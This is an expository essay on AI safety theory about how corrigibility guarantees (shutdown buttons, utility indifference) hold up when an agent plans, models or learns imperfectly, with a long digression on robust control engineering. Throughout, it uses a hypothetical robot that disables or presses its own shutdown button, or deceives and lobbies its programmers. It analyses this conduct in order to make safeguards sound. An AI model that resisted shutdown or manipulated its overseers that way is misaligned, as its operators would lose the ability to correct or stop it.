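# Knife-edge and approximation-robust safety guarantees under imperfect optimization

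## What toy safety guarantees assume and how real agents depart from them

Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to do what their designers intend, sometimes prove that a simplified agent in a simplified world is safe. A typical theorem assumes that the agent always finds the best plan, has correct beliefs and pursues exactly the goal its designers wrote down, and shows that it will, for instance, let people switch it off. A toy guarantee is a result of this kind, proved for a fully specified model of an agent and its environment.

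Nobody has built an agent that meets those assumptions. Real systems plan with limited computation, get facts wrong, and learn their goals from finite training data. A toy guarantee's practical value therefore depends on how it changes when its assumptions are only nearly true. Some guarantees are approximation-robust and weaken by a bounded amount, while others are knife-edge and can fail under an arbitrarily small error.

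### The idealized agent

Most of the proofs share one vocabulary. At each moment the world is in some state. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state (with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action), and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Since rewards arrive over time, theorists add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now. The expected value of a policy π is the average, over everything that might happen, of the discounted rewards:

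$$V(\pi) = E[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots]$$

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected value. In many models the agent can't see the whole state, so it uses its observations to assign a probability to each possible state. When theorists write that an agent "believes" or "wants" something, they mean these probabilities and the agent's rewards.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for each day it spends sorting parcels, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Sorting parcels forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The robot has a shutdown button, and there is a 20 percent chance that the operators will press it at the end of the first day, after which the robot earns nothing more. If they don't press it then, they never will. If the robot sorts parcels on the first day and leaves the button alone, its expected value is 1 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2. If it spends the first day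 disconnecting the button, it earns nothing that day but works undisturbed afterwards, for a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The optimal policy is to disconnect the button because the robot earns reward only while it runs, even though its reward function includes no penalty for being shut down.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied this problem in a model with only three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent, having seen which, acts again. A corrigible agent is one that is willing to be corrected or shut down, without resisting or manipulating the people who do it. The paper's authors asked what a utility function (the rule that scores outcomes for the agent) would have to look like for the agent to be corrigible about its button, and they listed five conditions. In plain words:

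1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press, whether by force or by talking people out of it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, or successors to itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Apart from all this, it pursues its normal goal.

The third condition matters for a robot that finds shutdown very rewarding and can't reach its own button. Such a robot might do something harmful on purpose so that the operators press the button for it. The fourth matters as soon as the robot writes software for the forklifts, because a shutdown command could otherwise stop the robot and leave the forklifts running. The fifth rules out the trivial solution of an agent that does nothing. Soares and his co-authors found no utility function that met all five. They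 said the button was a small model for studying correction in general, and they did not expect anyone to install one on a real agent.

The original corrigibility conditions are requirements on an agent's incentives. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates some of them as requirements on behaviour, including that the agent must not stop people from pressing the shutdown button. The difference hardly matters for a perfect optimizer, which does what its incentives favour, but it matters a good deal for an imperfect one. A utility function can satisfy every condition on incentives, yet an agent that maximizes it imperfectly may still disconnect the button.

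### Planning error, model error and learning error

Suppose the operators patch the warehouse robot by adding a penalty of 0.9 for disconnecting the button. Disconnecting is now worth 9 − 0.9 = 8.1, and leaving the button alone is still worth 8.2. The difference of 0.1 in favor of the safe option is the margin. A perfect agent leaves the button alone whenever the margin is positive, but an imperfect agent can still disconnect it for any of three reasons.

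Planning error is the expected value an agent loses, by its own objective, when it doesn't choose the best policy. Suppose the robot estimates the value of each plan by averaging over 100 simulated futures. Disconnecting the button gives 8.1 in every future. Leaving it alone gives 10 in a future without a press and 1 in a future with one. If 22 or more of the simulated futures include a press, leaving the button alone looks worse, so the robot disconnects it. This happens in about 35 percent of samples, even though the robot's beliefs about the world are correct and its reward is exactly what the operators intended. With 10,000 simulated futures, it happens in about 0.3 percent of samples.

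Model error is the gap between the agent's beliefs about the world or the human and the truth. If the robot plans perfectly but puts the chance of a press at 25 percent instead of 20, leaving the button connected seems to be worth 1 + 0.75 × 9 = 7.75, and the robot disconnects it. It would do the same at any estimate above about 21.1 percent. The agent can also be wrong about what people want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers agents that try to learn what humans value and obey a shutdown command because it carries information about which actions are good. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a game in which a machine helps a person while working out what the person wants.) The paper constructs scenarios in which programmers make mistakes in the set of reward functions the agent considers, and the agent loses its incentive to obey.

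Learning error is the gap between a learned reward, value or preference and the one the designers intended. Suppose the operators trained the robot on examples of what they disapprove of instead of typing in the charge of 0.9, and it learned a charge of 0.75. Disconnecting the button is then worth 8.25 to the robot, and leaving it alone is worth 8.2. Better planning makes things worse here, because a robot that simulates 100 futures will still leave the button alone fairly often by luck, while one that simulates ten million will disconnect it practically every time.

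"Approximation" therefore covers three distinct kinds of error, in planning, beliefs and goals. More computation reduces planning error but can leave the other two unchanged. Better data may improve beliefs and goals without correcting a planner's shortcuts. A proof that tolerates one kind of error may give no guarantee under another.

### Two guarantees compared

The simplest guarantee in *Corrigibility* rests on indifference. An agent that gets exactly as much from being shut down as from carrying on has no reason to interfere with the shutdown button. For the warehouse robot, the right payment on shutdown is 10, the value of running forever from that day on. If disconnecting or pressing the button takes no effort, only a payment of exactly 10 works, because the robot has a reason to disconnect the button at 9.99 and to press it at 10.01.

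Compensation that makes an agent indifferent to shutdown at first can later become too small. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an initially indifferent agent wins the lottery. Continuing to run is then worth far more to it than the compensation, so it gains an incentive to prevent its shutdown. Their remedy is to recompute the compensation as events unfold, which is difficult for an agent whose estimates are rough. A footnote adds that nearly correct compensation may suffice when interfering with the shutdown button takes a lot of resources, but that it must be closer to the exact value when interference takes fewer. Whether a guarantee is knife-edge can therefore depend on the situation as well as on the design.

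Nayebi's guarantee instead limits the chance that the agent breaks a safety condition to at most a constant times the size of its errors. The setting is a single round in which an AI assistant can act at once and disable its off switch, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. The assistant fails if it doesn't wait, if it lies, or if it takes a step that closes off future options. The constant in the bound gets smaller as the designer widens the margins by which safety outweighs the task.

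This guarantee is weaker than the first because it allows some failures even when everything is nearly right, but an engineer could use it. If the constant is large and the errors are moderate, however, the bound on the probability exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. The theorem also covers only some errors. Nayebi includes a term for planning error, called "control error", and one for learning error, called "model error", which measures mistakes in the learned objective. There is no separate term for an assistant's mistaken beliefs about the world.

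### Robustness to scale

In "Robustness to Scale", a February 2018 post on the online forum LessWrong, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked the general question of what happens to a safety proposal when the agent's own capabilities change. "Robustness" usually refers to changes outside the agent. LessWrong's *AI Robustness* page, for example, defines it as the ability to keep one's goal and capabilities when the data or the environment is different. Garrabrant distinguished three cases in which the agent's capabilities change.

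A proposal is robust to scaling up if it doesn't depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. Garrabrant tests this by imagining that the AI really does maximize whatever it is optimizing. A proposal fails if, for instance, designers restrict an AI so that its best remaining plan has a side effect they like, but a more capable AI finds a way around the restrictions. The 0.9 penalty on the warehouse robot raises the same concern. Soares and his co-authors had already objected that such penalties reward the agent for finding ways to interfere that the penalty's wording doesn't cover.

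Robustness to scaling down means that a proposal doesn't depend on the AI being capable enough. Garrabrant didn't expect a weakened system to keep working, only thought that it should fail gracefully. His example is a system that predicts what humans would say and takes only actions that the predicted humans would approve of. This is fine if the predictions are perfect. If they aren't, errors may multiply when the system stacks many predicted humans, each relying on the answers of others, and the whole system can end up optimizing for something close to a random goal. For instance, if each prediction is right 99 percent of the time, the mistakes are independent, and a decision depends on a chain of 100 predictions, the chance that all of them are right is about 37 percent. Limited capability here causes model error (wrong beliefs about people), which can then produce a wrong goal, so one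 kind of error can lead to another.

Robustness to relative scale concerns differences in capability between the parts of a system. If a part that suggests plans becomes much more capable than the part that checks them for flaws, it may find plans that exploit the checker's blind spots.

Most toy guarantees pass the scaling-up test almost automatically, at least when the agent's beliefs and objective are correct, because they already assume a perfect optimizer. They may not pass when scaled down. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, asks whether a design that works when the agent finds the true maximum of its objective is still safe when the agent only gets close. The survey adds that failing such a test doesn't necessarily rule out a proposal, but its designers then need a strong reason to think they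 are at the right scale.

One commenter on the 2018 post considered scaling down a less serious problem than scaling up, and saw no strong reason for concern if researchers can verify by experiment that a component is well above the level of capability at which the whole system would fail. This is a good answer wherever such a level exists. It exists for the patched robot, so its operators can check that it simulates 10,000 futures and not 100, and worry somewhat less. But if disconnecting and leaving the button alone were worth exactly the same, no number of simulations would be enough, since any leftover error could determine which one the robot chose. The check also has to be on the right component, because a robot that learned a charge of 0.75 would pass every test of its planning.

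The commenter was also not very worried about relative scale, because researchers can often measure how two parts compare. Another participant objected that when the two parts play different roles in a game, training may improve one faster than the other.

Four years later, in *Robustness to Scaling Down* (July 2022), published by the AI safety company Conjecture, Adam Shimi argued that the idea mattered more than he had thought. He had first seen it as a criticism for people whose solutions worked in the limit, and nobody then was close to having one. He changed his mind when he noticed how often people argue that all of alignment reduces to a single problem. Some researchers hold, for example, that interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained network) would be enough, because anyone who could see everything an AI is thinking could catch every problem in advance. Shimi was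 willing to grant this for complete interpretability, but the argument fails if the interpretability is merely good.

Shimi's other example is the claim that aligning many AIs with many people reduces to aligning one AI with one person. This may be true if "aligned" means that the AI has learned what the person would want on full reflection and pursues it. It is much less clear if "aligned" means that the AI does as it is told without killing anyone, which Shimi thought we were likely to achieve much sooner. In both examples he weakens the safety scheme but not the AI's capabilities, which departs from Garrabrant's usage. A reader asked how any approach could be expected to survive a flaw in itself. Shimi answered that he wasn't demanding that. He objected that these reductions require solving an especially ambitious version of the problem, and that nobody had given a good reason to expect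 to solve it.

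## Why a small error can reverse a choice while barely changing its value

The patched warehouse robot leaves its shutdown button alone because leaving it connected is worth 8.2 and disconnecting it is worth 8.1. If the operators cut the penalty for disconnecting from 0.9 to 0.79, the value of disconnecting rises to 8.21. The best value the robot can achieve increases by only 0.01, which anyone watching its average reward would probably miss, but the robot now disconnects the button every time.

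The best achievable value is the maximum over the available options, so it can't change by more than the largest change in any one option's value. But which option is best can change abruptly. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a simple example in which an agent moves along a line and its reward is c times its position. The agent should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. Suppose the line runs from −1 to 1. The best reward is 0.001 both at c = 0.001 and at c = −0.001, but the agent collects it at opposite ends of the line. A change in the world can have the same effect. In the paper's other example, an agent has to outrun a treadmill to reach a reward, and a slightly faster treadmill matters only if the agent was barely outrunning it before.

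Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, works out the general case for agents that collect rewards over time. Take two reward functions that never differ by more than δ. The value of an action is the reward now plus γ times the best value available afterwards. Switching reward functions shifts the first part by at most δ, and the second by at most γ times the largest shift anywhere. So the largest shift Δ satisfies Δ ≤ δ + γΔ, which gives

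$$\Delta \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The robot's discount factor is 0.9, so an error of 0.01 in each day's reward can change a value by 0.1, which is the robot's whole margin.

A small enough error in the reward can't make a clearly worse action optimal, but it can stop an action that tied for best from being optimal. If one action is strictly best, and stays so for all nearby rewards, the agent's behaviour changes continuously with the reward. With a finite list of actions, it doesn't change at all until the error is big enough to create a tie. If several actions tie, Xu shows how to produce a jump by raising the value of one of them by a tiny ε, then working backwards to the reward function that gives exactly these new values. This function differs from the old one by at most (1 + γ)ε, and the raised action is now the only optimal one. However small ε is, an agent that had been choosing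 uniformly at random among m tied actions moves (m − 1)/m of its probability to the raised action, which is half when two actions tie.

### Two bounds on unsafe choices

Suppose every unsafe action is worse than the best action by at least D in the agent's own objective, and the agent's planning error is at most e, so that it loses at most e in expectation. No choice loses less than zero, and an unsafe choice always loses at least D. The expected loss is therefore at least D times the chance of an unsafe choice:

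$$D \cdot P(\text{unsafe}) \le E[\text{loss}] \le e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(\text{unsafe}) \le \frac{e}{D}$$

With D = 0.1, an agent with a planning error of 0.001 takes an unsafe action at most 1 percent of the time, and one with a planning error of 0.01 at most 10 percent. At 0.1 or above, the bound rules nothing out. The bound is exact for the robot that averages 100 simulated futures. That robot disconnects the button about 35 percent of the time and loses 0.1 whenever it does, so its planning error is about 0.035, and the bound is 0.035/0.1, or 35 percent. Nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the agent, because an agent might make all its mistakes on the unsafe action that loses the least value.

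The expectation doesn't show when the mistakes happen. Suppose the robot made a new choice about its button every day, each time with a margin of 0.1 measured from that day. Measured from the start, a mistake t days later reduces the value by only 0.9^t × 0.1, which is less than 0.01 after 22 days. A robot with a planning error of 0.01 over its whole life could therefore disconnect the button with certainty on day 23. To limit the chance of an unsafe action on a particular day, e has to be the loss measured from that day on.

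The other bound concerns an agent that optimizes exactly but misjudges what its options are worth. Say it misjudges each by at most h. The safe option can look worse than it is by h, and the best unsafe option can look better by h, so the gap between them as the agent sees it is at least

$$D - 2h$$

The agent always makes the safe choice as long as 2h is below D, so with D = 0.1, h has to stay below 0.05. Above that threshold, this bound allows the agent to choose wrongly every time. The planning-error bound, by contrast, gets worse gradually.

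If the agent misjudges only one of the options, its error can be nearly as large as D before its choice changes. The robot that overestimated the chance of a button press misjudged only the value of leaving the button alone, and it did not switch until it had undervalued that option by the full 0.1.

An agent with both faults still sees a gap of at least D − 2h and loses at most e by its own estimates, so its chance of an unsafe action is at most e/(D − 2h). With D = 0.1, a misjudgment of h = 0.03 and a planning error of e = 0.01, this bound is 25 percent. It would be 10 percent with only the planning error and zero with only the misjudgment.

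### How small model errors add up over a long horizon

An agent that plans with a wrong model of the world will misjudge its plans, and the simulation lemma limits by how much. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002, in work on how agents should explore, and it is now a standard tool in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward). Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the modelled reward. Let ε_T be the largest error in the modelled transitions, which one gets by adding up the differences between true and modelled probabilities over all possible next states. A transition error of 0.001 thus means that the model puts 0.0005 of the probability in the wrong place. For any policy, the true value V and the value V̂ according to the model satisfy

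$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. It is also the highest value any policy can have here. A reward error changes the value by at most ε_R at each step, so the bound on the total error grows in proportion to the horizon. An error in the transition probabilities can also recur at every step, but each time it can affect all the reward the agent would have earned from then on, so the bound grows with the square of the horizon.

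| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible value | 100 | 1,000 |
| Lemma's bound for a transition error of 0.001 | 4.95 | 499.5 |
| Lobel and Parr's tight bound for the same error | 4.7 | 333 |
| Largest transition error that keeps h below 0.05 | about 0.00001 | about 0.0000001 |

A horizon ten times as long makes the bound a hundred times as large, and the error grows from about 5 percent of the highest possible value to about 50 percent. The last row may be more worrying for safety, because protecting a margin of 0.1 at the longer horizon requires a model a hundred times as accurate. Estimation error usually shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so this takes roughly ten thousand times as much data.

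Part of this is an artefact of the usual proof. The proof lets the model misplace a new 0.0005 of the probability at every step forever, until it has misplaced more than there is. At γ = 0.9999 the bound for a transition error of 0.001 is about 50,000, when no policy can be worth more than 10,000. Lobel and Parr track instead how much the true and modelled futures still agree. After t steps at least a fraction (1 − ε_T/2)^t of the probability is in the same place in both, and this leads to

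$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)}$$

This bound never exceeds the highest possible value, and it can't be tightened. The worst case has two states. In the real world, an agent in the good state stays there and receives a reward of 1 at every step, but in the model it has probability ε_T/2 at each step of slipping into a state that gives no reward and has no exit. For small errors the new bound is almost the same as the old one, so the better proof barely changes the last row of the table. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites this tightness as a reason to look for improvements in the model's training objective rather than in further analysis.

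An agent that plans perfectly inside a wrong model can lose up to twice the model's value error, because it can overrate the plan it picks and underrate the plan it should have picked, each by up to that error. This is the same factor of two as in D − 2h.

The lemma is pessimistic for the warehouse robot. With γ = 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, it guarantees the safe choice for transition errors up to about 0.0011. The robot's choice actually reverses when it estimates a probability of 21.1 percent instead of the true 20 percent, which is a transition error of about 0.022, roughly twenty times larger. The gap arises because the lemma covers errors on every day and about every option, whereas this robot is wrong about one event on one day.

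### Four classes of guarantee

The two bounds and the simulation lemma make it possible to sort toy guarantees by what they rest on.

*Tie guarantees*, which form the knife-edge class, depend on the agent valuing a safe and an unsafe option exactly equally. The standard example is utility indifference, which compensates an agent just enough to make it indifferent to shutdown. Here D = 0, so e/D is infinite and 2h can't be below D.

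A *margin guarantee* requires the safe option to be better by some D above zero. Both bounds apply, and how useful the guarantee is depends on how large D is compared with the expected errors. A margin of 0.1 is ample if an agent misjudges its options by 0.001, but useless if it misjudges them by 0.2.

A *bounded-loss guarantee* limits what the agent loses under the true objective to some multiple of its error. Examples include the simulation lemma and many results about proxy rewards (stand-ins for the reward the designers really want). These guarantees are approximation-robust by construction, but they limit lost value rather than unsafe behaviour. An agent can disconnect its shutdown button and stay well within the bound if disconnecting it loses little value under the true objective. Guaranteeing safe behaviour also requires a margin D, the least value that an unsafe action loses. If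 the expected loss is at most C times the error ε, the chance of an unsafe action is then at most Cε/D. The guarantee from Nayebi has roughly this structure.

A *limit guarantee* describes what the agent does as its data grows without bound. Suppose the robot estimates the chance of a button press from records of other robots' first days. With enough records, its estimate converges on 20 percent and it leaves the button alone. With 100 records, it makes the wrong choice about 35 percent of the time, just like the robot that simulated 100 futures. Real robots have finite data, so the guarantee doesn't cover them unless someone also proves how fast the estimate converges, which would make it a bounded-loss guarantee. A robot that can learn only from its own button has a further problem, because after disconnecting the button it can no longer find out whether anyone would have pressed it.

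### Three checks on any result

The class of a guarantee isn't enough to judge it by, because two results in the same class can have very different constants. The simulation lemma always gives a bound that is a multiple of the error, but it multiplies the transition error by 4,950 at a discount of 0.99 and by 499,500 at 0.999. Such a result is worth relying on only if the bound still guarantees something when realistic numbers are put in.

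It also matters whether the error is an average or a worst case. The condition 2h < D requires the error on every option to be within h, but engineers usually measure the average error on some dataset. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives two versions of the simulation lemma. One uses the largest model error over all states and actions, which is hard to know. The other uses the error under the policy that collected the data, which is easier to measure, but it adds a term for how far the agent's policy departs from that one. This second bound is useful if the agent behaves much as the data collectors did, but it consists mostly of the added term if the agent has found something new to do. Nayebi likewise states the learning error as a mean-squared error, so the result depends on whether the mean is taken over the situations the agent will meet.

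The average size of a robot's errors does not determine how often it chooses wrongly. Suppose the robot misjudges the value of every option by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, and disconnecting the button is worth 0.1 less than leaving it alone. With one way of disconnecting, the robot chooses wrongly about 8 percent of the time. With 100 ways, each equally bad and each misjudged independently, it chooses one of them about 68 percent of the time. The typical error is the same in both cases, but the robot picks the option it rates highest, and having more ways to disconnect makes it more likely that it overrates at least one of them enough to choose it.

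Stronger optimization can help or hurt. For the warehouse robot, this depended on whether the robot had learned the right charge. Both effects also appear in an agent that doesn't always take the best option but chooses each with probability proportional to exp(value/T), where the "temperature" T sets how random it is. An agent behaves like this if its objective includes a bonus for randomness, called entropy regularization. Xu proves that this bonus removes the jumps, so a small change in the reward produces a correspondingly small change in behaviour, but it also means the agent always takes some bad actions.

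| | Chance of disconnecting, T = 0.1 | Chance of disconnecting, T = 0.02 | Chance of disconnecting, perfect optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct charge of 0.9 (safe option ahead by 0.1) | 27% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Exact tie | 50% | 50% | either, depending on how it breaks ties |
| Learned charge of 0.75 (unsafe option ahead by 0.05) | 62% | 92% | 100% |

Sharper optimization makes the agent safer in the first row and more dangerous in the last. The middle row shows that randomness doesn't fix a guarantee that depends on a tie. It removes the jump, but the agent still disconnects the button half the time.

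### Optimal control and its missing margins

Control engineers ran into a version of this problem in the 1970s. A controller reads measurements from a machine and adjusts the machine's inputs, as an autopilot moves a rudder. In the linear-quadratic problem, the machine's next state is a linear function of its present state and the input, plus random noise, and the goal is to minimize the sum of squared deviations from the target and squared effort. If the controller can measure the whole state, the optimal controller is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which multiplies the state by a fixed matrix. If the measurements are partial and noisy, the controller first estimates the state with a procedure called a Kalman filter. The optimal combination of filter and regulator is called the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller.

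Both are optimal for the machine in the designer's equations. A stability margin measures how far the real machine's response can differ from the model's before the feedback starts to amplify deviations instead of damping them. It is a tolerance for model error, unlike the margin D, which is a difference in value. According to Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, theorists in the early 1970s had not formulated stability margins mathematically for machines with several inputs, and they designed optimal controllers on the assumption that the model was accurate enough. In one classified study, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made it surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also had disappointing results.

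The first results for the regulator that measures the full state were very good. P. K. Wong proved in 1975 that it stays stable if the machine responds at least half as strongly as the model predicts, with no upper limit, even when several inputs are off at once. Safonov and Athans then showed that it also tolerates phase shifts (lags or leads in the response) of up to 60 degrees in each input. These results hold for every such regulator in the standard continuous-time case, whatever the machine.

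It would have been natural to expect something similar once the Kalman filter was in the loop, since the filter is optimal too. The abstract of Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answers in three words: "There are none." The paper consists of one example with two state variables. The machine responds m times as strongly as the model predicts, so that m = 1 means the model is right, and the filter goes on assuming m = 1 whatever the truth. Two positive numbers set the design: q, the weight on deviations from the target, and σ, the strength of the noise. With f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), stability requires at least

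$$1 - \frac{d+f-4}{2df} < m < 1 + \frac{1}{df}$$

As q and σ grow, the product df grows without limit and the upper end approaches 1. If q and σ grow together, the lower end also approaches 1. For any tolerance, however small, there are values of q and σ for which the optimal controller falls short of it. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design separately. He also pointed out that increasing the noise in the model, which engineers had considered a makeshift way to improve a design, could make it worse.

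In *doyle counterexample*, an undated letter to Doyle, Skogestad reports that with q = σ = 1, the LQG controller is stable only for m between 0.92 and 1.06, while the regulator that measures the full state is stable for any m above 0.47. Raising σ to a trillion lowers the upper limit for LQG to about 1.0000002. Even as q and σ approach zero, the formula caps m at 1.0625, which Skogestad considers unacceptable in practice.

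The letter also contains a partial defence. In Doyle's example a single disturbance hits both state variables at once, which is unusual. If the designer instead assumes that the disturbance enters with the control input and is extremely strong, the LQG controller recovers nearly all the tolerance of the full-state regulator. So a designer can often fix the problem, but only after noticing it, and the optimality proof doesn't reveal it. Skogestad mentions reviewers who recommend model predictive control, a popular method that keeps re-planning over a short horizon, because it comes with proofs of stability. Most of those proofs assume perfect measurement of every state. He usually replies that this assumption fails in the application at hand and that adding an estimator may make robustness arbitrarily poor, as Doyle's paper shows.

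*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that when a controller is designed as if an estimated model were the truth, the extra cost grows only with the square of the model error, with or without full measurement. This is a strong bounded-loss guarantee, since halving the error quarters the loss. It holds because cost is flat at its minimum, so a slightly wrong controller raises the cost very little. The result is consistent with Doyle's example because it applies only when the model error is below a threshold that depends on the machine. An error that makes the system unstable makes the cost infinite, and Doyle's example shows that such an error can be arbitrarily small.

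The constants are large even in simple cases. One of the paper's bounds for the full-state regulator contains a factor of 200 times the ninth power of a number that measures the size of the system and its solution. For a one-dimensional system in which that number is 2, about as small as it gets, and deviations halve at each step under optimal control, the bound applies only if the model error is below about 0.003. A rival design by Dean and colleagues, which allows for model error from the start, loses performance in direct proportion to the error. It is therefore worse when the model is very good, but it tolerates much larger errors, and Mania and colleagues accept that robustness matters more than the fast rate when uncertainty is moderate.

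Fragility also increases the data needed to learn a good controller. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower bound on the extra cost of any method that turns recorded data into a controller. The bound rises as the cost becomes more sensitive to errors in the model, and falls as the data carry more information about the features of the model to which the cost is sensitive. For a variant of Doyle's machine, the data requirement is very high. A better algorithm can't avoid it, and neither can the common technique of giving the controller a longer history of measurements. Better-chosen experiments or a redesigned machine might reduce it.

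The field's main response to the LQG problem was to include model error in the design problem. In robust control, which took shape from the late 1970s, engineers design a controller that works for every machine in a specified set around the model. The best-known method, H-infinity control, limits the worst amplification of disturbances at any frequency instead of optimizing average performance under random noise. In *Robust and optimal control*, Doyle (1996) called this a compromise on performance, because it treats ordinary noise as if an adversary had chosen it. He accepted the compromise because one method could then handle both noise and model error. By 1996 researchers could combine a statistical treatment of noise with a worst-case treatment of the model, and the distinction between robust and optimal control had more or less disappeared.

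By then Doyle also dismissed the margins that had made the full-state regulator look so good as "of no practical value". Skogestad's figures suggest one reason is that the guarantee covers errors in response strength, while heavier optimization makes the controller more vulnerable to delay. When the weight on deviations in the example rises from 1 to 1,000, the regulator's tolerance for a wrong response strength improves further, but the longest delay it can tolerate falls from 0.27 seconds to 0.045.

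*Robust, fragile, or optimal?* (Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1997) used examples from the literature to show that controllers designed by H-infinity and several other optimal and robust methods could be extremely fragile to errors in their own coefficients. The designers had allowed for differences between the machine and its model, but had assumed that the controller would be built exactly as calculated. By the published measure, one controller for a magnetic suspension system could tolerate a change of only about 0.0000000000001 percent in its coefficients.

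Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1998) debated this problem in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"*. Mäkilä objected that the problem was well known, came from badly chosen examples, and could be fixed by changing either the optimization criterion or how the controller is implemented. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed with all three claims.

Nine years later, Moreira and Basilio (2007) recalculated the examples in *Fragility problem revisited*, and their results largely support Mäkilä. The suspension controller can in fact tolerate a 6.58 percent change in all its coefficients, which range in size from about a thousand to nearly 10^18. The smallest destabilizing change was an 80 percent change in the smallest of the large-scale design's denominator coefficients, and the original measure had divided that change by the size of the whole list of coefficients.

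Another of the 1997 controllers was fragile even under the better measure. Its designers had maximized its tolerance to a machine that responds too strongly, reaching a factor of 3.5. But the controller went unstable if the machine responded 0.08 percent too weakly, and it could tolerate a change of only 0.04 percent in its coefficients. Part of this was due to a calculation error, but the corrected version still tolerated only 0.14 percent. Moreira and Basilio attribute the fragility to the design criterion, because for this machine, increasing the tolerance to overly strong responses reduces the tolerance to weak ones. When they optimized for both together, the resulting controller was simpler, stayed stable for responses between about 0.75 and 1.5 times the predicted strength, and tolerated a change of 14.2 percent in its coefficients.

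## Guarantees that need exact indifference, and how a small bonus repairs them

Utility indifference, which gives an agent just enough utility on shutdown that it doesn't care whether the button is pressed, grew out of a cruder safeguard. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator who will blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI that planned to defect would first take control of the explosives or the person. If it valued being destroyed exactly as much as defecting successfully, it would have no reason to take control of either, and its simplest plan would leave the detonator alone.

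The designers can't just type in the right payment, because they don't know what the AI could earn by defecting. Armstrong therefore computes it from the AI's own utility function u. Let X be the event that sets off the explosives. Sort all possible futures into groups that share the same history up to the moment of X. Within each group, let U₁ be the average utility of the futures in which X happens, and U₀ the average of the others. The modified utility function v is

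$$v = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } X \text{ does not happen} \\ u - U_1 + U_0 & \text{if } X \text{ happens} \end{cases}$$

The correction subtracts the expected value of a shutdown and adds the value of carrying on. For the warehouse robot, this gives the payment of 10, so the robot's expected value at the end of the first day is p × 10 + (1 − p) × 10 = 10 for every probability p of a press. Armstrong proves that, in general, the agent's decisions before X do not depend on p.

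Armstrong wanted X to be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant. Another reason for this choice was that the correction could require dividing zero by zero if the AI worked out in advance how X would turn out.

A shutdown button pressed by humans is harder to handle, because the agent's behaviour affects whether they press it. Soares and colleagues prove that if the payoff for shutdown is far enough from the right one, the agent will try to change the chance of a press, for instance by deceiving the programmers, even when doing so otherwise lowers its utility. In their simplest model, the right payoff is the most utility the agent could have obtained without a press.

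### How much error the compensation can have

Suppose the payment is wrong by x, and the agent can shift the chance of a press by d. The shift is then worth x × d to the agent. If the shift is free, the agent makes it however small x is. If it costs c, the agent makes it only when

$$x \cdot d > c$$

The proof by Soares and colleagues contains almost the same inequality, except that the cost term is multiplied by the probability that nobody presses the shutdown button. The factor is there because their shutdown payoff replaces everything else the agent has earned or lost.

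For the warehouse robot, disconnecting the button lowers the chance of a press from 20 percent to zero, so d is 0.2. If the robot presses the button itself, the chance rises from 20 to 100 percent, so d is 0.8. The payment arrives a day later, which multiplies its value by 0.9. If either kind of interference takes the whole first day, c is 1, and the robot tolerates large errors. If the interference is quicker, the robot tolerates only much smaller errors.

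| Reward lost by interfering | Payments at which the robot leaves the button alone |
|---|---|
| 1 (a full day's work) | 4.45 to 11.38 |
| 0.1 | 9.45 to 10.13 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 to 10.01 |
| 0 | exactly 10, and then only if it breaks the tie that way |

Too much compensation is four times as risky as too little here, because the robot can raise the chance of a press by four times as much as it can lower it. If the operators pressed the button only 1 percent of the time, a robot that needed a day to disconnect it wouldn't do so even with no compensation, but excess compensation of 1.13 would lead the robot to press it. Designers who expect to use a button rarely should probably err toward too little compensation.

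In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated an agent that runs a car factory. A petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and loses 2 afterwards. An electric car earns 1 throughout. In each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman tried to stop the lobbying by changing the reward that electric cars earn after the press. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, at 2.5 for an earlier one, and at 2 it didn't lobby. Since lobbying means building one fewer car, values within about 0.2 of 2 should work as well, but Holtman tested only values half a unit apart.

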